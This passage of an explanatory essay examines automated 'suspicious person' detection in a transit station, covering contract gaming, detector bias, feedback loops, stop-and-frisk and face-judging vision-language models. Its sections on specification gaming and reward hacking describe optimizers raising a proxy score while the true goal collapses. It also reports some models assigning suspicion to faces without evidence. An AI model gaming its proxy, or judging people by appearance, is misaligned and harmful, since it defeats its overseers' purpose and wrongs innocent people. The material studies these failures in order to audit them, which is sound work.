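| Setting | Thieves caught | Harmless people checked | Hit rate | Value per day |
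|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 4 | 10 | 29% | \$3,900 |
| Medium | 7 | 200 | 3.4% | \$5,000 |
| Loose | 9 | 5,000 | 0.2% | −\$41,000 |

The vendor will choose the loose setting, which is by far the worst for everyone else. Moving from strict to medium disturbs 63 more harmless people for each extra thief caught, and moving from medium to loose disturbs 2,400 more for each. If the contract paid for a high hit rate instead, the vendor would choose the strict setting and catch only four thieves, so neither contract leads to the medium setting.

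Paying for thieves caught would be safe if the product had only the strict and medium settings, because medium is better by both measures. Adding the loose setting makes the pair of measures hackable.

The operator can repair the contract by subtracting a penalty for harmless people:

$$\text{score} = \text{thieves caught} - \lambda \times \text{harmless people checked}$$

With the values in the table, $\lambda$ is 0.01, but she doesn't need to know it exactly. The medium setting scores highest as long as she considers one theft as bad as between 63 and 2,400 needless checks. She may find it much easier to agree with passengers on that range than on an exact weight for each check.

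She could also limit guards to 200 needless checks a day, which again leads the vendor to the medium setting. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose a similar remedy, in which the machine must leave everything the score omits unchanged. In their other remedy, the person revises the score at regular intervals. That works in their model if the machine wastes no resources and changes things slowly enough for the person to react. In the station, both the penalty and the limit require somebody to count the harmless people, and the original contract gives nobody a reason to count them.

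### Gaming, error and an unsettled definition

Gaming requires optimization pressure, meaning that a person or training procedure keeps choosing whatever scores higher. The vendor who selects the loose setting because it pays more is gaming the contract. The bench alarm that strong shadows set off at Willesden Green was an error, because nobody had chosen the software for its sensitivity to shadows. A nightly flag on the rough sleeper is neither gaming nor error as long as the staff have not decided whether they want it.

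*Correlated Proxies* (2024), a paper on reward hacking, offers a way to separate gaming from ordinary poor performance. It requires that the proxy and the true goal be correlated under existing practice. Gaming occurs if optimizing the proxy then produces a worse result than existing practice did. Suppose the station's guards used to catch five thieves a day and needlessly check 20 people, which is worth \$4,800 by the same reckoning. The station was usually better off on shifts when they caught more thieves, so the count was a reasonable proxy. The loose setting raises the count to nine but leaves the station far worse off than before.

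Skalse and colleagues point to experiments in which the proxy and the true goal improved together at first, and then the true goal collapsed while the proxy kept rising. The operator can look for this pattern by having staff review a small random sample of people and clips after every software change. The vendor's payment must not depend on that sample, or the vendor will have reason to optimize it too. If the score and the sample results both improve, the remaining mistakes are probably plain errors that more work may fix. If the score rises while the sample results decline, more work will make matters worse.

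### Learning the scenery

A detector trained on labels for whole videos can fit those labels by responding to the type of street or the quality of the camera instead of the crime. *Exploring Background-bias for Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos* (Liu and Ma, 2019) calls this problem background bias. *Unbiased Multiple Instance Learning for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (Lv, 2023) describes the symptoms as false alarms on harmless clips that share the context of the crimes, and missed anomalies that look different from the ones in the training data.

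Abdulaziz and Bondarev looked for this bias in footage without any crime. They sorted the UCF-Crime videos into two groups by each of twelve properties, such as resolution, crowding and location. For each property, they calculated how often each detector scored a random video from the first group higher than a random video from the second. An unbiased detector would do so 50 percent of the time. The detectors' results ranged from 56 to 71 percent for resolution and from 17 to 47 percent for color encoding. The width of the camera's view made almost no difference.

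Much of this bias probably comes from the large pretrained networks that turn video into numbers for the detector. On features from one such network, I3D, a minimal detector responded to color almost as strongly as GS-MoE, one of the most elaborate, with 22 and 17 percent. Training the detector can also make the features worse at separating crime from ordinary footage. Abdulaziz and Bondarev tested how well features separate the two within a video when the correct labels for the rest of that video are known. Features from the pretrained network VideoMAEv2 reached 93.9 percent, but those inside UR-DMU, a detector trained on top of it, reached only 76.1 percent. Detectors built on CLIP showed no such loss.

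The bias inflates the usual AUROC less than one might expect because, except for color encoding, it mostly affects criminal and ordinary frames alike and cancels out. However, the bias would not cancel out in a station that uses one threshold for all its cameras. Abdulaziz and Bondarev warn that such a detector could raise a permanent false alarm on some cameras and miss crimes in settings it does not associate with crime.

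Competition for higher scores puts pressure on researchers but gives them little information about which detector is better. Abdulaziz and Bondarev resampled the 290 test videos 1,000 times to find out which differences in AUROC were larger than chance would produce. Among detectors that shared a pretrained network, no difference of 0.4 to 0.5 points passed this test, although researchers have published improvements of that size. Researchers who always keep the higher-scoring version will therefore often keep one that scored higher by chance.

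A video's setting can also be legitimate evidence. In *Context-structured Video Anomaly Detection with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a method that considered the setting correctly classified a video of a parking lot at night as normal, since parked and moving cars belong there. But a model can rely too much on an ordinary setting. The baseline model in the same experiments described a subway clip as typical public activity and missed its anomaly.

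The station operator can test for the shortcut by comparing scores for uneventful footage across her cameras. She can then lower the resolution of one recording, or remove its color, and score it again. She can also paint over the people in a flagged clip and rescore it. If the score barely changes, the detector was not responding to anything the people did.

### Counting arrests that have nothing to do with the purpose

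Organizations, like software, can end up pursuing a proxy instead of their goal. A program meant to find attackers at airports will almost never find one, so its managers need something else to count. TSA reported arrests as a measure of SPOT's performance, although it could not directly link any of the early ones to terrorism. GAO found that the agency had no measures of progress toward the program's actual goals. Meanwhile, the number of officers grew almost fifteenfold between March 2007 and July 2009, and the administration asked for another \$20 million a year.

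*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows mathematically how a small reward for a means can lead a system to pursue the means instead of the end. Suppose a team gets 20 points for stopping an attacker and, as encouragement, one point for each arrest, which is taken as a sign of useful work. If the team can make an arrest every day, and finding an attacker takes years, it will earn far more by concentrating on arrests.

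The arrest figures do not prove that anyone at TSA gamed them. Gaming would mean that officers or managers changed whom they selected in order to produce more arrests. If nobody did, the agency was just using a poor measure of success. In both cases, the warning sign is that the successes are concentrated in categories outside the program's stated purpose. For example, a station that buys software to reduce theft should be worried if the vendor's annual report is mostly about rough sleepers.

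The best protection is to write down before the program starts which results will count. An auditor can then compare only those results with what random checks would have found.

### Reporting everyone to be safe

A fixed rule requires American banks to report cash transactions over \$10,000. Since 1996, banks have also had to file a suspicious activity report on anything they consider suspicious in their customers' transactions. The government uses both kinds of report to decide whom to investigate. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006), an economic model of these reports, says the government left "suspicious" vague on purpose. People who know which signs a detector looks for adapt to them, as money launderers do when they split a large deposit into several of just under \$10,000.

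A bank can be fined heavily for failing to report money laundering, but not for reporting an innocent customer. In Takáts's model, the bank gets a high or low signal about each transaction, and the signal is correct with probability $\delta$. The bank then decides whether to report the transaction, but a report can't convey how suspicious the bank was.

If 1 percent of transactions are laundering and $\delta$ is 0.9, the probability of laundering after a high signal is

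$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.1} \approx 8.3\%$$

After a low signal, it is about 0.11 percent. Let $q$ be this probability, $I$ the chance that investigators uncover laundering the bank did not report, $F$ the fine and $c$ the cost of filing a report. Once the bank has its signal, it files a report if

$$q\,I\,F > c$$

Suppose a report costs \$100 and investigators uncover 10 percent of unreported laundering. With a fine of \$100,000, the bank can expect to lose \$833 by ignoring a high signal and \$11 by ignoring a low one, so it reports only high signals. With a fine of \$1 million, ignoring even a low signal costs \$112 on average, more than the cost of a report, so the bank reports everything. The share of reports that concern laundering then falls from 8.3 percent to 1 percent, the same as the share among all transactions, so investigators learn nothing from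 the reports. In the model, banks pay to write these reports, but investigators prosecute no more laundering than if they had received none.

Takáts recommends lowering fines, though not so far that banks stop looking, and charging a fee for each report so that false alarms also cost the bank money. Takáts also finds, surprisingly, that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because investigators would then be looking harder, which already makes the bank more likely to pay for a missed case.

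The evidence available in 2006 fitted Takáts's model. Fines and reports had both risen in the United States, while prosecutions for money laundering had fallen. Other changes could have caused this, and later research from Italy is more encouraging. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found that banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts's model, which also predicts that some pressure is useful. But it means that a rising number of reports alone doesn't show that banks are reporting everyone to protect themselves.

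Suspicious activity report filings in the United States are still rising. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026) counts more than 4.1 million reports in 2025, 8 percent more than in 2024, with over half of them from banks, savings associations and credit unions. ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025) gives a higher total of 4.7 million for fiscal year 2024, or 12,870 a day, and OlarteMoure's *Where Dirty Money Stops* gives 4.8 million for fiscal year 2025, along with more than \$1.3 billion in civil penalties. Different year-ends cannot explain a gap this large, so combining these figures into one trend would be misleading.

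The station would have the same problem if the operator disciplined guards for every theft they missed but never for stopping a harmless person. The guards would stop more and more people without catching more thieves. The operator could test for this by asking them to rank a week's stops by how worried they had been, then comparing the ranking with what they found. If the most worrying stops caught thieves much more often than the rest, the guards could tell the difference and were making the other stops to protect themselves. If stops caught thieves about equally often across the ranking, the guards may be unable to recognize thieves, and changing how they are disciplined would not help much.

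### When flags produce the next training labels

If the software retrains on what guards find, its flags influence its own future training data, because guards look where it sends them. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem in software that sends police to neighborhoods with many recorded crimes. It models the software as an urn with balls of two colors, one for each neighborhood. Police draw a ball, patrol the matching neighborhood and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of that color. When the neighborhoods have crime rates of 10 and 11 percent, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the one with 11 percent.

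A simplified version shows how this happens. Guards make 1,000 patrols a month across the station's two halls. A patrol finds an incident 10 percent of the time in the north hall and 11 percent of the time in the south hall. The software divides the patrols equally in the first month, and after that in proportion to the incidents found the month before. The table gives the average results.

| Month | Patrols, north | Patrols, south | Incidents found, north | Incidents found, south |
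|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 13 | 242 | 758 | 24 | 83 |
| 25 | 92 | 908 | 9 | 100 |
| 49 | 10 | 990 | 1 | 109 |

After two years, the records contain about eleven times as many incidents from the south hall as from the north hall, although the real difference is 10 percent. The operator can correct this by dividing incidents by patrols. In month 25, that gives 9 incidents in 92 patrols for the north hall and 100 in 908 for the south hall, close to the true rates. Ensign and colleagues make the same correction by discarding records. If 90 percent of patrols go to one neighborhood, the software ignores 90 percent of the incidents police discover there and 10 percent of those in the other neighborhood.

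Ensign and colleagues also simulated patrols with data from Oakland, California. The two areas with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379 incidents. Dividing patrols in proportion to estimated drug use would have sent 56.7 percent of them to the first area, but the simulation moved toward sending all of them there. With the correction, it settled near the proportional share. Including crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it. These results assume that police discover crimes, and residents report them, in proportion to the true rates. They acknowledge considerable evidence against that assumption, and their correction might not work if the assumption is false.

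Whether the loop defeats the system's purpose depends on what that purpose is. If every patrol goes to the south hall, guards find 110 incidents a month instead of 105, so a manager who only wants to find as many incidents as possible should send them all there. Ensign and colleagues assume a different goal, that each area should get patrols in proportion to its crime. Whichever goal the manager has, the loop soon leaves almost no information about the north hall in the records, and a later rise in thefts there could go unnoticed.

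A detector can create the same loop within a single hall. If supervisors' responses to its alerts become the labels for the next version, that version won't learn to find the pickpocket either. A steady rise in one camera's share of alerts is a warning sign, especially if passengers are not reporting more thefts. Staff can look for what the software misses by reviewing a random sample of unflagged footage, much as TfL's team searched old recordings for fare evasion. Sending a small share of patrols to randomly chosen places serves the same purpose.

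### Whether "gaming" is the right word

Some of these failures may not count as specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues' definition requires an intended outcome, and Skalse and colleagues need a true objective to compare with the proxy. An operator who asks for "suspicious people" has supplied neither. If the software flags the rough sleeper every night, it does what the station manager wanted but not what the theft officer wanted, and neither has grounds to accuse the vendor of gaming the specification.

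That objection is fair in the case of the rough sleeper. Calling the flags on him gaming would imply that there was a right answer, and it would let the operator blame the vendor for a decision she never made. But people can agree that a result is bad without agreeing on what would be good. None of the three, the theft officer, the station manager or the suicide-prevention worker, wants the flags to depend on the camera's resolution. If a change raises the score but makes the result worse for all three, it is reasonable to call it gaming, whichever of them is right about the rough sleeper.

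The purpose of monitoring can be clear even when the definition of "suspicious" is vague. No rule defines exactly which transactions are suspicious, but FinCEN, the agency that collects banks' reports, wants monitoring to produce "highly useful information for law enforcement". A bank that reports every customer does not provide such information, however "suspicious" is defined.

The operator can apply this to her own software by showing each of the three samples of flags from before and after the vendor's latest change, without saying which is which. If all three prefer the older flags even though the score has gone up, she should raise this with the vendor. If they disagree, she and her staff have to agree on the definition first.

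## Measuring who gets flagged

Even if the theft officer, the station manager and the suicide-prevention worker agreed on a definition of suspicious behavior, most of the false alarms from a system using it could still fall on one small group of passengers. Disparate flagging means flagging harmless members of one group more often than harmless members of another. It can happen even if nobody intends it and the software has no data on who belongs to which group.

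### One time limit for people with different waits

Suppose 90 percent of the station's passengers belong to group A and 10 percent to group B. Most of group B live along a branch line with fewer trains, so they wait longer. Members of A stay in the hall for 4 minutes on average and members of B for 7, with a standard deviation of 2 minutes in both groups. The two groups steal equally often. The software flags anyone who stays for more than 8 minutes.

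That limit is two standard deviations above A's average but only half a standard deviation above B's. If the stays follow a normal distribution, and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of that distribution below $z$, then

$$P(\text{flag} \mid A) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{8-4}{2}\right) \approx 2.3\%, \qquad P(\text{flag} \mid B) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{8-7}{2}\right) \approx 31\%$$

Among 1,000 passengers, the software flags about 20 of the 900 in group A and 31 of the 100 in group B. Group B therefore accounts for about 60 percent of the flags, and a guard who sees only the alerts could easily conclude that its members cause more trouble.

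The operator might respond to the false alarms by raising the limit:

| Limit | Share of A flagged | Share of B flagged | Flags per 1,000 passengers | B's share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 16% | 69% | 212 | 33% |
| 8 minutes | 2.3% | 31% | 51 | 60% |
| 10 minutes | 0.13% | 6.7% | 8 | 85% |
| 12 minutes | 0.003% | 0.6% | Under 1 | 96% |

A higher limit flags fewer people in both groups, but B's share of the remaining flags grows. Real waiting times don't fit a normal distribution exactly, and the longest ones fit worst, so the last two rows are only illustrative.

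A separate limit of 11 minutes for group B would flag 2.3 percent of each group, but the software would have to work out each person's group and treat the same nine-minute wait differently in each. A better rule would count how many of their own trains people let leave. If B's longer stays come entirely from the timetable, this would remove the difference without sorting anyone into a group.

### Why small groups score as anomalous

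Learning what is normal from recordings does not solve this problem, because behavior that is common in a small group is still rare in the station as a whole. With the same group sizes, the probability of a behavior $x$ is

$$p(x) = 0.9\,p_A(x) + 0.1\,p_B(x)$$

Suppose the members of B now use wheelchairs and take the ramp and the elevator, so their paths differ from everyone else's. Paths vary equally around each group's average, and the two groups hardly overlap. The most typical member of B follows a path only one-ninth as probable as that of the most typical member of A. A detector that scores people by $-\ln p(x)$ therefore scores the wheelchair user higher by $\ln 9$, or about 2.2.

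A member of A would have to be 2.1 standard deviations from A's average to score as high. A threshold at that score would flag 3.6 percent of A and practically everyone in B. A stricter threshold that flagged only 1 percent of A would still flag 13 percent of B. The detector would flag the two groups equally often if they were the same size, or if they moved in the same way, whatever their sizes.

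*Fair Outlier Detection* (2020) warns that a detector may treat the majority's behavior as mainstream and so flag minorities more often. In *FairOD*, Shekhar, Shah and Akoglu (2020) showed this in a simulation. As they made one group smaller, its outlier scores and flag rate rose relative to the other group's. One of their examples is surveillance software that picks out people in public places for the police to stop and frisk.

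Removing group membership from the data does not help much, because other details, such as a zip code, can reveal it. Shekhar and colleagues built a detector, also called FairOD, that uses group membership during training but not when it scores people. Training brings the groups' flag rates closer together while keeping the ranking of people within each group close to that of an ordinary detector. Without the ranking requirement, a detector could equalize flag rates by flagging people at random. The method assumes that the ordinary detector ranked people correctly within each group.

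Small groups do not always fare worse. Ding, Xi and Akoglu (2024), in *Outlier Detection Bias Busted*, simulated two groups of 1,000 people with equal shares of true outliers, then removed up to 80 percent of one group. They compared four detectors:

- Isolation forest separates people by making random cuts through the data, and gives high scores to those whom a few cuts can isolate. It wrongly flagged more of the smaller group.
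- An autoencoder did the same, because a small group contributes little to the total error that training reduces, so the network reconstructs its members poorly.
- Local outlier factor compares how crowded the data is around each person with how crowded it is around that person's neighbors. It wrongly flagged more of the larger group, because the outliers in the shrinking group no longer stood out from their sparse surroundings.
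- FairOD treated the two groups about equally.

FairOD did worse when Ding and colleagues simulated people who misreport their group and some related details, which splits that group into many small clusters. When one group's measurements were noisier and the outliers were scattered, all four detectors wrongly flagged more of that group. In the station, a tracker that follows wheelchair users less accurately could have the same effect.

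All of these results come from simulated data, which lets researchers control one cause at a time but does not show how large the effect would be in a real station. A buyer who knows only that a product uses anomaly detection cannot predict which group it will flag too often.

Comparing one trait at a time can also miss unfair flagging. Davidson and Ravi's *A Framework for Determining the Fairness of Outlier Detection* gives an example with eight people: two married men, two unmarried men, two married women and two unmarried women. A detector flags only the married men and the unmarried women. Half of the people it flags are women and half are married, the same as in the whole group, so it looks fair on each trait even though it flags everyone in two of the four subgroups and no one in the other two.

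With $m$ yes-or-no traits, there are $2^m - 1$ combinations, or 1,023 for ten traits. If an auditor tested each at the usual 5 percent significance level, about 51 would look unfair by chance even if the detector treated everyone alike. The auditor should therefore choose the combinations that matter most in advance, or confirm any apparent unfairness on new footage.

### Labels that record past enforcement

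A detector trained on labeled examples can learn a difference between groups that the labelers introduced. Suppose one visitor in 1,000 steals in each of two groups, A and B, but guards have watched B more closely and caught 40 percent of its thieves, compared with 20 percent of A's. Among 900,000 visitors from A and 100,000 from B, the records contain 180 thieves from A and 40 from B, so the recorded theft rate is twice as high in B.

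A model trained on the records may therefore flag more of B. If the operator tests it on other records from the same guards, the higher rate will look accurate. The feedback loop that Ensign and colleagues studied can then widen the gap.

Labels can also differ after people are caught. In *Floyd et al v. The City of New York et al*, a federal court ruling on New York's police, Judge Shira Scheindlin (2013) found that among people who were arrested or issued a summons after a stop, Black people were 30 percent more likely to be arrested than white people suspected of the same crime. If officers arrested 40 of every 100 white suspects in this group, they would arrest about 52 of every 100 Black suspects. A model trained to treat arrests as the serious cases would learn that difference as if it were a difference in behavior.

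### Stop-and-frisk in New York

The case concerned one of the largest programs in which people acted on an open-ended idea of suspicion. Between January 2004 and June 2012, New York police officers made about 4.4 million stops under the rule from *Terry v. Ohio*, which requires specific facts. They frisked 52 percent of the people they stopped and found a weapon in 1.5 percent of those frisks. They took no further action in 88 percent of stops.

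About 52 percent of the people stopped were Black, 31 percent were Hispanic and 10 percent were white. In 2010, the city's population was roughly 23 percent Black, 29 percent Hispanic and 33 percent white.

Officers recorded their reasons for a stop by ticking boxes on a form. From 2004 to 2009, they ticked "furtive movements" on 42 percent of the forms for stops that did not begin with a radio call. In 2009 alone, the share was nearly 60 percent. One officer testified that the term could include changing direction, looking over a shoulder, being fidgety, stuttering or "going in and out of a location". Another gave the example of someone on a bench outside a building who bends down and quickly stands up again. These descriptions would also cover the lost tourist and the street vendor in the station.

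The box was a poor sign of crime, since stops were 18 percent more likely to lead to an arrest when officers left it unticked. By 2009, officers failed to name a specific suspected crime on 36 percent of the forms, up from 1 percent in 2004.

After a nine-week trial, Scheindlin ruled that the city had violated constitutional protections against unreasonable searches and racial discrimination. Jeffrey Fagan, the plaintiffs' expert, estimated that at least 200,000 stops had lacked reasonable suspicion. Scheindlin thought the true number was probably far higher, partly because Fagan had accepted combinations such as "furtive movements" and "high crime area" as sufficient grounds for a stop. The city argued that many stops had prevented crimes, but it offered no evidence of any lawful stop that had done so without also producing grounds for an arrest.

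The two sides also disagreed about what to compare the stops with. The city's experts compared the race of the people stopped with the race of local crime suspects. Scheindlin rejected this because the people stopped were overwhelmingly innocent, and there was no reason to assume innocent people resemble suspects. She preferred Fagan's comparison, which accounted for the local population and local crime rates. It showed that police stopped Black and Hispanic people more often than white people within the same neighborhoods, including neighborhoods with little crime.

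Police unions tried to continue the appeal, but the following February an appeals court sent the case back to the trial court for a settlement, the ABA Journal reported.

### How much evidence officers had

A low hit rate could mean that officers had moderate evidence in every stop, or that they had good evidence in a few and almost none in the rest. In *Precinct or Prejudice?*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) distinguished between these possibilities for stops in which officers suspected someone of illegally carrying a weapon. They trained a statistical model on 301,513 such stops from 2009 and 2010, using what an officer could have known beforehand, such as the time, the place, the person's appearance and the reasons ticked on the form. They used the model to estimate the chance of finding a weapon in each of 288,158 stops from the next two years.

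In 43 percent of these later stops, that chance was below 1 percent. The results differed by race:

| | Black people | Hispanic people | White people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weapon stops | 61% | 30% | 4% |
| Stops in which officers found a weapon | 2.5% | 3.6% | 11% |
| Stops with less than a 1% chance of a weapon | 49% | 34% | 19% |

Most of the weapons were knives. The hit rates also depend on which stops an auditor includes. Across all 4.4 million stops, whatever the suspected crime, officers found weapons in 1.0 percent of stops of Black people and 1.4 percent of stops of white people, a much smaller gap.

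Some of the racial gap in hit rates for weapon stops came from where officers made the stops. Most were in high-crime areas, where many residents were Black or Hispanic and officers stopped people of any race on less evidence. The hit rate for white people was 4.5 times the rate for Black people across the city, and twice the rate on average within the same area.

To adjust for other differences, Goel and colleagues estimated what the hit rate for stops of Black people would have been if each person had been white and everything else about the stop had been the same. The estimate was 3.8 percent, compared with the actual 2.5 percent. This suggests that officers stopped Black people on weaker evidence, though the officers may have noticed things that the forms did not record.

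Location mattered even more in public housing. Officers found weapons on about 1 percent of the Black people they stopped there. According to the model, the rate would have been 1.3 percent if those people had been white, and 2 percent if they had been stopped on the street in the same precinct. A station operator could produce a similar disparity by putting her most sensitive software in the hall used mainly by group B, even if she treated everyone in that hall the same.

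The model also showed how many stops officers could have avoided. The 6 percent of stops with the highest estimated chance of finding a weapon would have recovered half of the weapons, and the top 58 percent would have recovered 90 percent. Black people made up 61 percent of those stopped on suspicion of having a weapon, but 44 percent of those in the top tenth of stops.

Officers can't mentally calculate a model with thousands of terms, so Goel and colleagues reduced it to a point score based on three reasons for a stop. A suspicious object counts for three points, and a suspicious bulge and the sights and sounds of criminal activity count for one point each. Officers make the stop if the total reaches a threshold set for their area. This rule would have recovered half of the weapons with 8 percent of the stops. "Furtive movements" got no points because it did not help the simplified model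 predict who had a weapon.

The rule would probably work somewhat less well on the street than its test results suggest, because officers filled in the forms after each stop, and one who had just found a knife may have been more likely to tick "suspicious object". The model also learned only from people whom officers had already chosen to stop, so officers could use it to decide against a stop but not to pick people out of a crowd. Police might argue that stops deter people from carrying weapons even when officers find none. Goel and colleagues reply that deterrence was not the reason officers gave for these stops, and that an effective tactic can still be illegal.

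### Which rates an audit should compare

An auditor can calculate three rates for each group: the flag rate $r$, which is the share of the group that the detector flags, the false positive rate $f$ and the hit rate $h$. These rates can't all be equal in two groups with different base rates $\pi$, unless the detector never flags a harmless person. There are two ways to write the share of a group that is both harmless and flagged:

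$$r(1-h) = f(1-\pi), \qquad \text{so} \qquad f = \frac{r(1-h)}{1-\pi}$$

If $r$ and $h$ are the same in both groups but $\pi$ is not, $f$ must differ. The difference is tiny for rare crimes. The conflict becomes serious when the operator also wants to catch the same share of thieves in each group.

Suppose there are 10,000 people in each group, with 100 thieves in A and 200 in B. The first row gives the detector's results for A, and the others give four possible results for B.

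| | Flag rate | False positive rate | Hit rate | Thieves caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 4% | 3.2% | 20% | 80 of 100 |
| Group B, same hit rate | 8% | 6.5% | 20% | 160 of 200 |
| Group B, same false positive rate | 4.8% | 3.2% | 34% | 160 of 200 |
| Group B, same flag rate | 4% | 2.4% | 40% | 160 of 200 |
| Group B, same flag and hit rates | 4% | 3.3% | 20% | 80 of 200 |

With equal hit rates, a guard can trust alerts about both groups equally, but harmless members of B are twice as likely as harmless members of A to cause one. Equal false positive rates give harmless people in both groups the same risk of being flagged, but an alert about someone in A is then less likely to be right than one about someone in B. In the last row, all three rates are nearly equal across the groups, but the detector misses 60 percent of B's thieves, which is bad for their victims.

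Researchers disagree about which rate to equalize. Shekhar and colleagues aim for equal flag rates. When base rates differ, Ding and colleagues instead divide the ratio of the flag rates by the ratio of the base rates. In the second row, both ratios are 2, so the result is 1, which counts as no bias, even though the detector flags harmless members of B twice as often. Scheindlin's objection to the city's comparison applies here too, because B's harmless members are not responsible for its thieves.

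The station operator can avoid much of this dispute because thieves are so rare at the station that each group's flag rate nearly equals its false positive rate. She can therefore measure differences in flagging without knowing which group steals more. Dividing by base rates would require that knowledge, and her records may reflect whom the guards used to watch.

She does need to know who belongs to each group, and guessing from video can hide a disparity. In the example with the 8-minute limit, suppose annotators assign 10 percent of each group to the other. Because A is much larger, half of the people they label as B belong to A, and B's apparent flag rate falls from 31 percent to 17 percent. Asking a sample of passengers which group they belong to would be more accurate, if they agree to let the operator link their answers to the alerts.

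### How equal hit rates can hide bias

Hit rates are a popular test for discrimination because an auditor can calculate them from records of stops alone. *No Runs, Few Hits, and Many Errors*, a law-review article on New York's stops, explains the reasoning behind the test. An unbiased officer who wants to find as much as possible would make fewer stops in any group with a low hit rate, so the rates should become equal. A lower rate for one group then suggests that officers stop its members on weaker evidence.

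This test can give the wrong answer when the risks are spread differently within each group. Suppose guards know how likely each of these passengers is to be carrying stolen goods:

| | 100 lower-risk people | 100 higher-risk people |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% each | 30% each |
| Group B | 10% each | 50% each |

If guards search everyone whose risk is above 20 percent, their hit rate is 30 percent in A and 50 percent in B. The test suggests bias against A, even though the guards applied the same rule to everyone. Now suppose they also start searching lower-risk people in B. They search 200 people in B and find stolen goods on 60, so the hit rate falls to 30 percent, the same as in A. The test no longer detects bias, even though guards now search low-risk people in B and leave alone people in A with the same risk.

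The average hit rate is misleading because it includes people whom guards would have searched under any rule. An auditor should compare hit rates across groups only among people whose risk was just high enough for a search. This is hard with guards because they do not write down a probability, but software records a score for everyone, so the operator can pick out the people who scored just above the threshold. At her station, with about one theft a day, it could take years to collect enough cases, so false positive rates will be more useful for a first audit.

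### Judging strangers by their faces

Comparing groups also fails to reveal when a detector treats everyone equally badly. *FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tested eight vision-language models on 1,505 cropped photographs of adults' faces, labeled by gender, race and age. It asked each model 69 questions about every photograph, covering hiring, law enforcement and healthcare. One question was whether the person looked suspicious in a public place, and the possible answers were "yes", "no" and "cannot tell".

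A face alone provides no evidence for most of these judgments, so the researchers usually counted only "cannot tell" as a sound answer. Some questions included the relevant facts, for example that a candidate had all the required qualifications, and a sound answer had to be based on those facts. The figures in the table are averages across the three subjects unless labeled with a single subject.

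| | Llama-3.2-Vision | GPT-5.2 | Ovis2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answers | 21.9% | 77.1% | 93.8% |
| Sound answers on law enforcement | 7.0% | 86.4% | 84.3% |
| Association rate: assigned a role or status without evidence | 99.0% | 6.9% | 5.4% |
| Gap between groups in the association rate | 0.7 points | 4.4 points | 7.1 points |
| Gap between groups in unfavorable answers | 6.2 points | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
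| Free-text answers rated as biased | 14.6% | 1.8% | 12.2% |

Llama-3.2-Vision had the smallest gap in the association rate because it almost never declined to answer for anyone. An auditor who looked only at that gap would have ranked it the fairest of the eight, even though its answers were baseless for every group.

The association rate measures only whether a model gives an answer, not which answer it gives. A model that called every man a police officer and every woman a suspect would have a rate of 100 percent for both groups, and so no gap. Equal rates therefore don't show that a model treats groups equally. Llama-3.2-Vision had the largest gap of any model in unfavorable answers, such as calling someone a threat.

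GPT-5.2 had the smallest gap in unfavorable answers and the highest share of sound answers on law enforcement, though nearly one in seven of its answers there was unsound. It did worst on hiring, where 67.4 percent of its answers were sound. Many of the hiring questions included enough facts to settle the answer.

Khazaie and colleagues conclude that the main failure is unwarranted inference rather than unequal treatment. In law enforcement, the models assigned a role or status without evidence about 28 percent of the time on average, while the average gaps in unfavorable answers were between 1.2 and 2.1 percentage points. These numbers measure different things, and a small gap in percentage points can still be a large relative disparity. In healthcare, InternVL3 gave unfavorable answers for about 0.1 percent of Asian people and 0.9 percent of Black people, a gap of only 0.8 points but a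 rate nine times as high. An audit should report both the gap and the ratio between groups.

The study has no confidence intervals, and another language model rated the free-text answers for bias. Some of the free-text questions asked what a guard might wrongly find threatening, so an answer could count as biased just for describing other people's prejudices. A cropped face contains less information than a clip of someone moving through a ticket hall, but this makes it a good test of how much a model infers from appearance when it has no behavior to judge.

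Other studies found differences between groups in smaller or older models. Malik, Abdullah and colleagues (2025), in *Ask Me Again Differently*, asked five small models about 100 personality traits, wording each question in five ways. On average, each model gave significantly different answers for different groups on at least 98 of the traits. This score counts a trait if any wording produces a significant difference, so with five independent tests an unbiased model could score up to about 23 by chance. The results are far above that, but the score does not measure how large the differences are. The wording also changed the answers, so an audit that asks about suspicion in only one way could miss a bias.

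Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) found in *VisBias* that models could refuse direct questions about a person's income or religion and still describe groups differently. The models linked the word "doctor" mainly to men and "nurse" to women, although the researchers had collected equal numbers of photographs of men and women in each occupation. In systems such as QVAD, one model describes a clip and another judges the description, so such differences could pass from the first model to the second even if no one asks about a group.

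The operator can check for this by blurring the faces in a few hundred clips and running them again. If the flags change, the model was relying partly on faces. She should also compare results by location, because of the neighborhood differences in the Ring videos.

### Whether human watchers would be fairer

Supporters of detection software can reply that guards and police officers are biased too, and that their decisions are harder to audit. The New York case supports the second point. The court needed weeks of testimony to examine 19 stops. In seven of them, no officer testified, because nobody could identify the officers or the officers disputed that the stop had happened. For the millions of other stops, the court had only forms that officers had filled in themselves, and they had not done so for every stop.

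Software can be easier to audit than a guard because an operator can rerun it on the same clip with one detail changed and compare the scores, whereas a guard can't repeat a first impression of a passenger. Software has this advantage only if the vendor allows audits and the operator keeps the scores and recordings. Goel, Perelman and Shroff, two of whom worked on the study of weapon stops, argue that courts should judge police stops as programs instead of as isolated events, and that algorithms can help police reduce bias.

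New York also provides some evidence on accuracy. After the court rulings and the election of a mayor who opposed the tactic, weapon stops in the last four months of 2013 fell by 88 percent from the same months of 2012, and the hit rate rose from 3 to 11 percent. Goel and colleagues estimated that the rate would have been 17 percent if officers had made the same number of stops but chosen those the statistical model ranked highest. Officers improved without software, and the model might have helped further. But the model would have ranked only people officers had already picked, using the officers' own descriptions, which is much easier than watching everyone in a station.

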